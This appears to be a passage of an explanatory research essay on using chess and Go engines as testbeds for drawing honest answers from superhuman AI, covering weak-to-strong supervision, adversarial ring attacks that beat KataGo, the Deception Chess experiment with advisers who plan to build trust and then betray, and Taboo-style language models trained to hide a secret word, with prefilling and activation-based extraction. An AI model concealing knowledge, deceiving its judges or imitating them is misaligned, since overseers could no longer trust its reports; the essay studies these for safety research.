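Neural engines seem to have had less effect on the best chess players than on Go players. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared 11.6 million decisions by elite players with engines' recommendations. It found that the quality of play mostly rose steadily over four decades, and that the arrival of neural engines in the late 2010s made no significant difference to the best players, though its introduction says they improved markedly in that period. The data end in 2021, only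 three years after Leela Chess Zero appeared. Chess players had also been training with very strong engines since the 1990s, so they had less to gain. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, and a change in style may not show up in a measure of quality.

Go professionals, by contrast, improved their decisions by about two percentage points in less than two years, according to research by Choi and others cited by Bilalić and colleagues. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

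### Showing that a move works

A player who doesn't understand an engine's move can investigate it without language by trying alternatives. In the bishop puzzle, the player might wonder why White doesn't go to e3 at once. They can play that move, follow the line to the queen sacrifice and find that White is now losing. They can then try other continuations until the original move makes sense. The engine can respond to each one, but in effect it shows only that the alternative loses.

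The player has to generalise, because the engine's lines don't show that the pawn on h6 is what matters, which other squares would do as well, or when it is worth losing time to provoke such a pawn. The engine is useful for teaching because it can show which moves work in one position after another, but the learner still has to work out which concept they are missing.

Demonstrations can also take far more computation than choosing the move did. A sceptical player who wants to examine three options at each of five turns has 243 lines to go through, and some may have to continue to the end of the game. The outcome of a life-and-death problem in Go is usually clear after a few moves, but the value of a quiet move that gains two points more than the alternative may not be clear for a hundred moves. By then so much else has happened that the player can't easily tell what the move contributed.

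Chess has positions like this too. AlphaZero won games against Stockfish in which Stockfish was ahead in material and evaluated its own position as winning for a long time. If a strong engine's evaluation missed the problem until late in the game, a person following the moves may not see it either. Demonstration therefore works worst for long-term ideas, which are the ones people most want to learn.

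These limits affect weaker players more than grandmasters. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because they expected only players at the frontier of human knowledge to learn the concepts from examples, and they say that other players may need different teaching. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero in the second phase. This would show players why their solutions failed, but they would still have to find the general idea without help. A sentence describing which feature of the position to watch could help them find it.

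### Words for ideas found in a machine

People have already put some of AlphaZero's ideas into words by studying its games. DeepMind released ten of its chess games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. In 2019 Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan published the book *Game Changer*, which analyses themes that recur in AlphaZero's play. Schut and colleagues object that people who study the games interpret the engine's play using concepts they already have, and so may miss the ones they lack.

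Schut and colleagues also tried to describe their own vectors by linking them to familiar concepts. They drew a graph that connects concepts based on how strongly they are related and how often they occur together. The concept behind the bishop move has positive links to White's space advantage and to recapturing. Both fit the published lines, in which White gains space and wins back material after a sacrifice. But the words "space" and "recapture" are not enough to reconstruct the bishop move. Similarly, when Cui and colleagues gave o3 only the names of concepts, its play did not improve.

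Language models can now propose descriptions, and the method that Press and Golubev published in 2026 is the closest to a search for new ideas in words. A language model first states an idea, which is then tested on positions, the reverse of Schut and colleagues' method. This makes every idea readable from the start but limits the search to ideas that a language model can generate. A vector from AlphaZero's activations is not limited in this way, so it comes without a description. The two methods could be combined by asking a language model to describe what a vector's prototypes have in common and testing the description on further prototypes. However, Lin and colleagues found that language models could not reliably label the features of Leela's network, which is discouraging for this approach.

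For now, the grandmasters' own explanations may be the most useful descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts. The player who missed the quiet queen move explained, after seeing the solution, that on d2 the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects the pawn on f4, and will be better placed if White later pushes a pawn to b4. A club player could follow this explanation and learn from it, but the grandmaster didn't mention what the queen move has in common with putting a bishop on g5.

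## Judging board games as a testbed for knowledge beyond human level

Christiano proposed asking a Go program questions because he wanted to prepare for AI systems whose answers nobody will be able to check. For that purpose, a game is useful only if a method that gets honest answers from its engines would probably also work on other systems, such as one that knows more medicine than any doctor.

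### Four requirements for a testbed

In a useful testbed, the system has to know more than the people who judge its answers, or they could just correct it. The judges must share some concepts with the system, or they couldn't ask it questions or understand its replies. Someone must be able to establish the right answers afterwards. Bad methods must also have a real chance of failing, because if every method passed, we couldn't use the results to compare them.

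| Requirement | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| System better than its judges | Yes, against anyone | Yes in even games, though the best professional can win with a two-stone handicap |
| Shared concepts | Many, often with exact definitions, such as a pin or a passed pawn | Many, but some, such as good shape, have no exact definition |
| Answers that someone can check later | Endgame tables are exact for a few pieces, and Stockfish is reliable in most other positions | Playing a fight out settles many questions, but judgements of the whole board depend on KataGo or a similar engine |
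| Real chance of failure | Low for short tactics, higher for quiet positions | High with weak judges, who misjudge whole groups |

Go is probably the better game for testing honesty, because amateurs make large, predictable mistakes about a single fact, such as whether a group is alive. Chess has better answer keys and more commentary written by people, but a language model may have learned the answers from that commentary rather than from the engine.

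Games also have practical advantages. Anyone can download Leela or KataGo, record its activations and edit them, which outsiders can't do with the strongest commercial language models. The KataGo project also offers a network for very large boards, for use with a version of the engine that supports sizes up to 50 by 50, far larger than any board professionals study. Rating systems have already measured the skill of potential judges, so an experimenter could put the same question to players of 10 kyu, 1 kyu and professional rank, and see how well a method works as the gap between judge and engine grows. The experimenter can then grade the judges' answers against a long engine search.

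### Chess puzzles with weak teachers

OpenAI researchers used chess in this way in 2023, with language models on both sides. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human judge and a larger model for the superhuman system:

1. Train the small model, the supervisor, on 50,000 Lichess puzzles with the correct first moves.
2. Have it choose moves in another 50,000 puzzles, and keep its mistakes.
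3. Train a larger model, the student, on these moves.
4. Train a second copy of the larger model on correct moves, to find out how well it could have done.
5. Test all the models on 5,000 new puzzles.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct moves. If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, the student 36% and the copy 60%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap.

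Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, apparently because poor supervision kept them from showing ability they already had.

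Burns and colleagues put two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest, and each model taught the next on a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles. This improved the results, most of all for the largest students.

Burns and colleagues point out two differences between the experiment and the problem it imitates. First, the models had already seen many games by players rated 1800 or higher, so people had indirectly shown them good chess. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. AlphaZero and KataGo learned by self-play, which makes them closer to future systems in this respect. Second, future systems will probably have a detailed picture of how people think, which would make it easy to imitate a human judge. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors, so the experiment may understate the risk of such imitation. The students also answered only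 with moves, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak judges could draw out a good explanation.

Later work achieved much better results on similar puzzles by discarding most of the teacher's mistakes. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether its move was correct. They trained the students only on the moves that this network rated most likely to be correct. The table gives the share of puzzles solved after training on equal numbers of examples.

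| Student | Teacher | Random sample of teacher's moves | Trusted moves only | Official solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

The Qwen3 models learned at least as well from the trusted moves of a teacher that solved 6.9% of the puzzles as from the official solutions. A chain of students, each teaching the next, raised Qwen3-14B's score to 48.2%. The larger OLMo2 models still did much worse with the teacher's moves than with the official solutions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that OLMo2-13B recovered 76.1% of the official-solution performance, but they measure from zero. The formula used by Burns and colleagues measures from the teacher's score and gives 50%.

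They also used Stockfish to check trusted moves that differed from the official solutions, and many were at least as good. About two thirds led to a winning checkmate. When the researchers replaced the trusted moves with the official solutions, which changed fewer than 5% of the labels, Qwen3-14B's score dropped slightly, to 43.6%. Few other subjects have an independent, expert-level tool for correcting the reference answers.

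However, the method needs correct answers to train the network that selects which moves to trust. In the chess experiment, those answers came from the same collection of puzzles. No such collection would exist for questions beyond human knowledge, and the researchers found that a network trained on one kind of task transferred poorly to another.

### How much a game can hide

Christiano thought board games were useful because programs easily become superhuman at them, but he warned that they may not have much latent structure. He seems to have meant hidden facts that a system must infer to do its job. The AI that guards the diamond has to infer what is happening in the vault from camera images, which can mislead if someone tampers with the camera. A Go program doesn't have this problem because it receives the whole board, and everything else it could know follows from the stones and the rules.

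But consequences can also be hidden, such as the death of a group or the future moves that Leela computes. Christiano would have preferred judges with many connected concepts, so that their questions resembled real ones, but he thought the experiment would be interesting with any shared concepts at all. His warning is therefore a reason to expect less variety from games, not to rule them out.

KataGo is harder to use as a test because it predicts who will own each point, and this ownership map already nearly shows whether a group is alive. Experimenters should ask about something the map leaves out, such as which stone breaks a ladder, or remove the map from the output and try to recover the same information from the activations.

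Christiano points out that search, or a debate between two copies of the system, can settle many questions about Go. Judges could run the search themselves for those questions and wouldn't need the engine's answer, but nobody can check the engine's answer to a question that no search can settle.

An experimenter can escape the dilemma by having the network evaluate the position once, giving the judges no engine, and running a long search only afterwards, to mark the answers. This imitates situations in which the truth becomes known too late to help the judges. Suitable questions are those that the network gets right without search, amateurs get wrong, and a search can confirm. Questions about groups with false eyes in Go may often meet these conditions.

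Debate is harder to exclude, because a future overseer could use it too. Christiano was most worried about cases where debate fails because the system's categories don't match the judges'. He expected such cases in Go, but subtle ones. The change in what AlphaZero's network appears to treat as a threat might be an example. A debater could show an amateur how a capture works, but might not be able to show that the network draws the line between threats and non-threats in a different place. Nobody has yet found a question about Go on which debate with weak judges demonstrably fails.

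### Complete rules and honest engines

The rules of chess and Go are fully known, whereas people understand biology and economics only in part. The experimenter needs these rules to mark answers, and they do little to help an amateur judge a position, so they seem to be an advantage in a testbed. However, they also give some concepts unusually sharp definitions. A program could label a million pinned pawns overnight, but no program can label treatments as safe in the same way. QUEEN's nearly perfect answers about the board depended on labels that a program could produce, so they are weak evidence of how the same training would work with vague concepts.

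Experimenters can make the test harder by using terms that players understand but nobody can define, such as "initiative". This also makes the answers hard to mark. A compromise would be to train on vague terms but test them only in clear cases, where strong players all agree.

Engines also gain nothing by misleading people, since training rewards them for winning and nobody's reaction to an explanation affects the result of the game. Questioning an ordinary engine therefore can't show how a system would answer if it gained something from a false answer. This limitation matters less for studying human simulators, which mislead their users simply because training rewarded agreement with the judges.

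In Zane's *Deception Chess* (2023), a series on the forum LessWrong, some of the human advisers had a motive to deceive. A weak player, Alex, played against a computer with three stronger players advising him. One wanted Alex to win and the other two wanted him to lose, and Alex didn't know which was which. Zane put Alex at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, the advisers at up to 1500 to 1600, and the computer, Komodo 12, at 1200 to 1300. Without help, Alex could expect to score about 9% with a deficit of 400 points.

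Alex won the first game after about two and a half hours of play and discussion. Yet he was 70% confident that Aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging moves rather than people, rejecting risky suggestions and trusting moves that all three advisers recommended. He found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to think of a good one.

Two moments show how unreliable the signs of honesty were. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer also thought this was the best move but made up a worry that the queen could get trapped there, and Alex chose a quieter square. Computer analysis later found that the danger was real, so the made-up objection may have saved the game. On move 30, Zane recommended a pawn push that he believed led to a simple win. Everyone distrusted it because it looked like a sacrifice, and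 Alex played something else.

The result is weak evidence that people can use untrustworthy experts safely. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but Komodo's position collapsed first. The advisers were also club players who made mistakes. Zane organised only two games, and later suggested that language models with access to engines of different strengths could play all the roles. That would make hundreds of games possible and give the advisers a real advantage in knowledge. However, a model instructed to deceive may behave differently from one that learned to deceive during training.

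### Where superhuman engines go wrong

A testbed for knowledge beyond human level needs an engine that is better than people at the questions asked, which being better on average does not guarantee. Igo Hatsuyoron is a collection of Go problems that the Japanese master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki compiled in 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The problem involves several huge groups in races that a single move can decide, and early choices can matter 100 moves later.

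According to a 2019 post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm behind KataGo's early development, every earlier program failed almost completely on the problem, as did the June 2019 version of KataGo, which was already about as strong as the other leading open-source programs. People had meanwhile found many of the key moves.

KataGo's developers then trained it on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. About 70% of its games against itself started from the problem or from variations that mostly came from human solutions, and the rest were ordinary games. The developers never gave it people's judgments about which moves were best. It rediscovered one of the strangest human moves only in the last few days of training.

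After this training, KataGo suggested three new moves. The best human line had given Black a win by three points, but KataGo now estimated that White would win by one or two. The developers still considered the question open, because the network badly misjudged some positions and in some lines needed tens of thousands of playouts to find what seemed to be the right move. Even a faithful explanation of the June version's judgments would have repeated its mistakes.

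Other researchers search for such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs trained only to beat KataGo. They won more than 97% of games against it even when it searched enough to be superhuman, although amateurs could beat them. In the main attack, KataGo builds a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it, while KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Expert players have learned to use this attack themselves. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the paper's companion website, reports that the attack also works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and three other leading programs.

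KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program, and every defence failed.

| Program under attack | Playouts per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
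| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence by the researchers | 65,536 | 42% |

All four attacks in the table use rings. Another attack, which doesn't, beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 playouts by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo is already superhuman at 64 playouts.

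More search only partly protects an engine from adversarial attacks. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that one attack on the version with nine rounds of defence won 81% of games when that version used 512 playouts, and 4% when it used 4,096. But in positions from five games in *Adversarial policies in Go*, an earlier KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion playouts.

The third defence was to replace the network with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer program to professional strength, and it was also vulnerable to ring attacks. They suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn that a ring can be in danger. KataGo's own transformer networks came out after these tests, and no attacks on them appear to have been published yet. Their greater strength is not evidence that they are safe, because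 KataGo was also getting stronger throughout the earlier tests.

KataGo remains far stronger than people in ordinary play, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says that people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with two extra stones at the start. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values the stones at about 17 points. It also reports that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Shin kept his lead by avoiding fights. Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he began the last game 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, so KataGo made up only seven points. Professionals seem to share much of KataGo's knowledge, which is another reason to choose amateurs as judges.

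An engine's evaluations can also change without an opponent exposing flaws in them. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announces a new edition of KataGo's analysis of 9x9 openings. Most of the lines rated as draws in the 2024 edition are still rated as draws, but the evaluations of some other variations have changed greatly.

Experimenters who use an engine to mark answers should therefore check a sample another way, such as by having strong players examine positions with rings or other unusual shapes. A stronger engine of the same type may not help, because the same training could have produced the same blind spot.

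The blind spots could be useful, however. Suppose an amateur sees that a ring of white stones is doomed, while KataGo's ownership map assigns it to White with near certainty. A system that honestly reports the network's conclusion would say that the ring is alive. A human simulator would correctly say that it is dead, and so would a system that ignored the network and worked out the answer itself. Most tests of honesty use questions where the network is right and the judge is wrong. In ring positions the judge is right and the network is wrong, so they could catch a system that gets everything right without using the engine's knowledge. But the network's activations might encode the danger even if the network doesn't use that information, so experimenters would have to probe for it first.

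### Models that keep a secret word

Language models trained to keep a secret are an alternative testbed, and unlike game engines, they conceal what they know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, based theirs on the party game Taboo. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, each to give hints about a different word, such as "smile", without saying it. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints, and it also learned to reject users' guesses.

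The researchers then tried to recover the word. Some methods used only the model's text, such as prefilling, which starts the model's reply with words like "My secret word is" and has the model complete the sentence. Other methods read the activations at layer 32, either with the logit lens or with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Jiao and colleagues used on Maia-2. The table gives the share of models whose word came up in at least one of ten attempts.

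| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Ask directly | 0% |
| Ask with prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% |
| Prefill the reply before any hints | 15% |
| Prefill the reply after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Have another language model guess from the hints | 95% |
| Logit lens, one candidate per attempt | 35% |
| Logit lens, five candidates per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one candidate per attempt | 35% |
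| Sparse autoencoder, five candidates per attempt | 55% |

The activations clearly contained the secret, but the best method didn't use them. A model that played the game as intended found 95% of the words. Cywiński and colleagues discount this result because guessing from hints probably wouldn't work on a system that was hiding a goal. The rows with five candidates are also scored more leniently than the others, since ten attempts can produce up to 50 different words.

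Secret-word models meet two of the four requirements well, because experimenters know the right answer exactly and direct questions fail to elicit it. But the secret is a common English noun, so the model knows nothing that its judges couldn't understand at once. A Go engine, by contrast, doesn't hide the status of a group, but its knowledge has never been connected to words, and the judges can't recognise a correct answer. Finding a secret word therefore doesn't show that a method could translate an engine's knowledge, and a method that translates well might fail on a system that resists revealing what it knows.

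In a combined test, experimenters could train a system like QUEEN to play well and describe the board accurately, but always conceal one kind of fact, such as a threat to the user's queen. They would then know what the system was hiding, and could adjust how far the hidden fact was beyond the judges' ability. Nobody seems to have built such a system.

### What could carry over to other systems

Failures in games probably carry over to other fields better than successes. Go has exact rules, unlimited practice games and an opponent that exploits every weakness. Tseng and colleagues argue that if simple defences can't make a program robust there, developers shouldn't expect them to work in messier fields. The same reasoning applies to explanations. LoGos chose good moves but often gave wrong reasons for them, even though KataGo could check every move. Rewarding only correct decisions is unlikely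 to produce sound reasons in medicine, where checking is harder.

The experimental designs should carry over too. Researchers can compare a system with a twin that gets only text, as Harini and colleagues did, or remove a stated reason from the activations to see whether the decision changes. Neither test requires anything specific to chess. Such tests may be harder to run on other networks, such as language models, which lack the one-token-per-square layout that helps researchers locate information about the queen in some chess networks.

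The sizes of effects found in board games are unlikely to carry over to other tasks. Burns and colleagues tested the same approach on three kinds of task, and the results differed in direction as well as size. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap in chess but a larger share in standard language tasks. Teaching through intermediate models helped in chess, made little difference in preliminary language experiments and did not help in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

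Methods that depend on an engine's corrections are the hardest to transfer. Stockfish rejected bad lines in every round of QUEEN's training, and KataGo supplied the reward for LoGos. Developers can check code in a similar way by running tests. For a system that recommends an economic policy, nobody can try each alternative from the same starting conditions, so a method would have to work without such corrections from the beginning.
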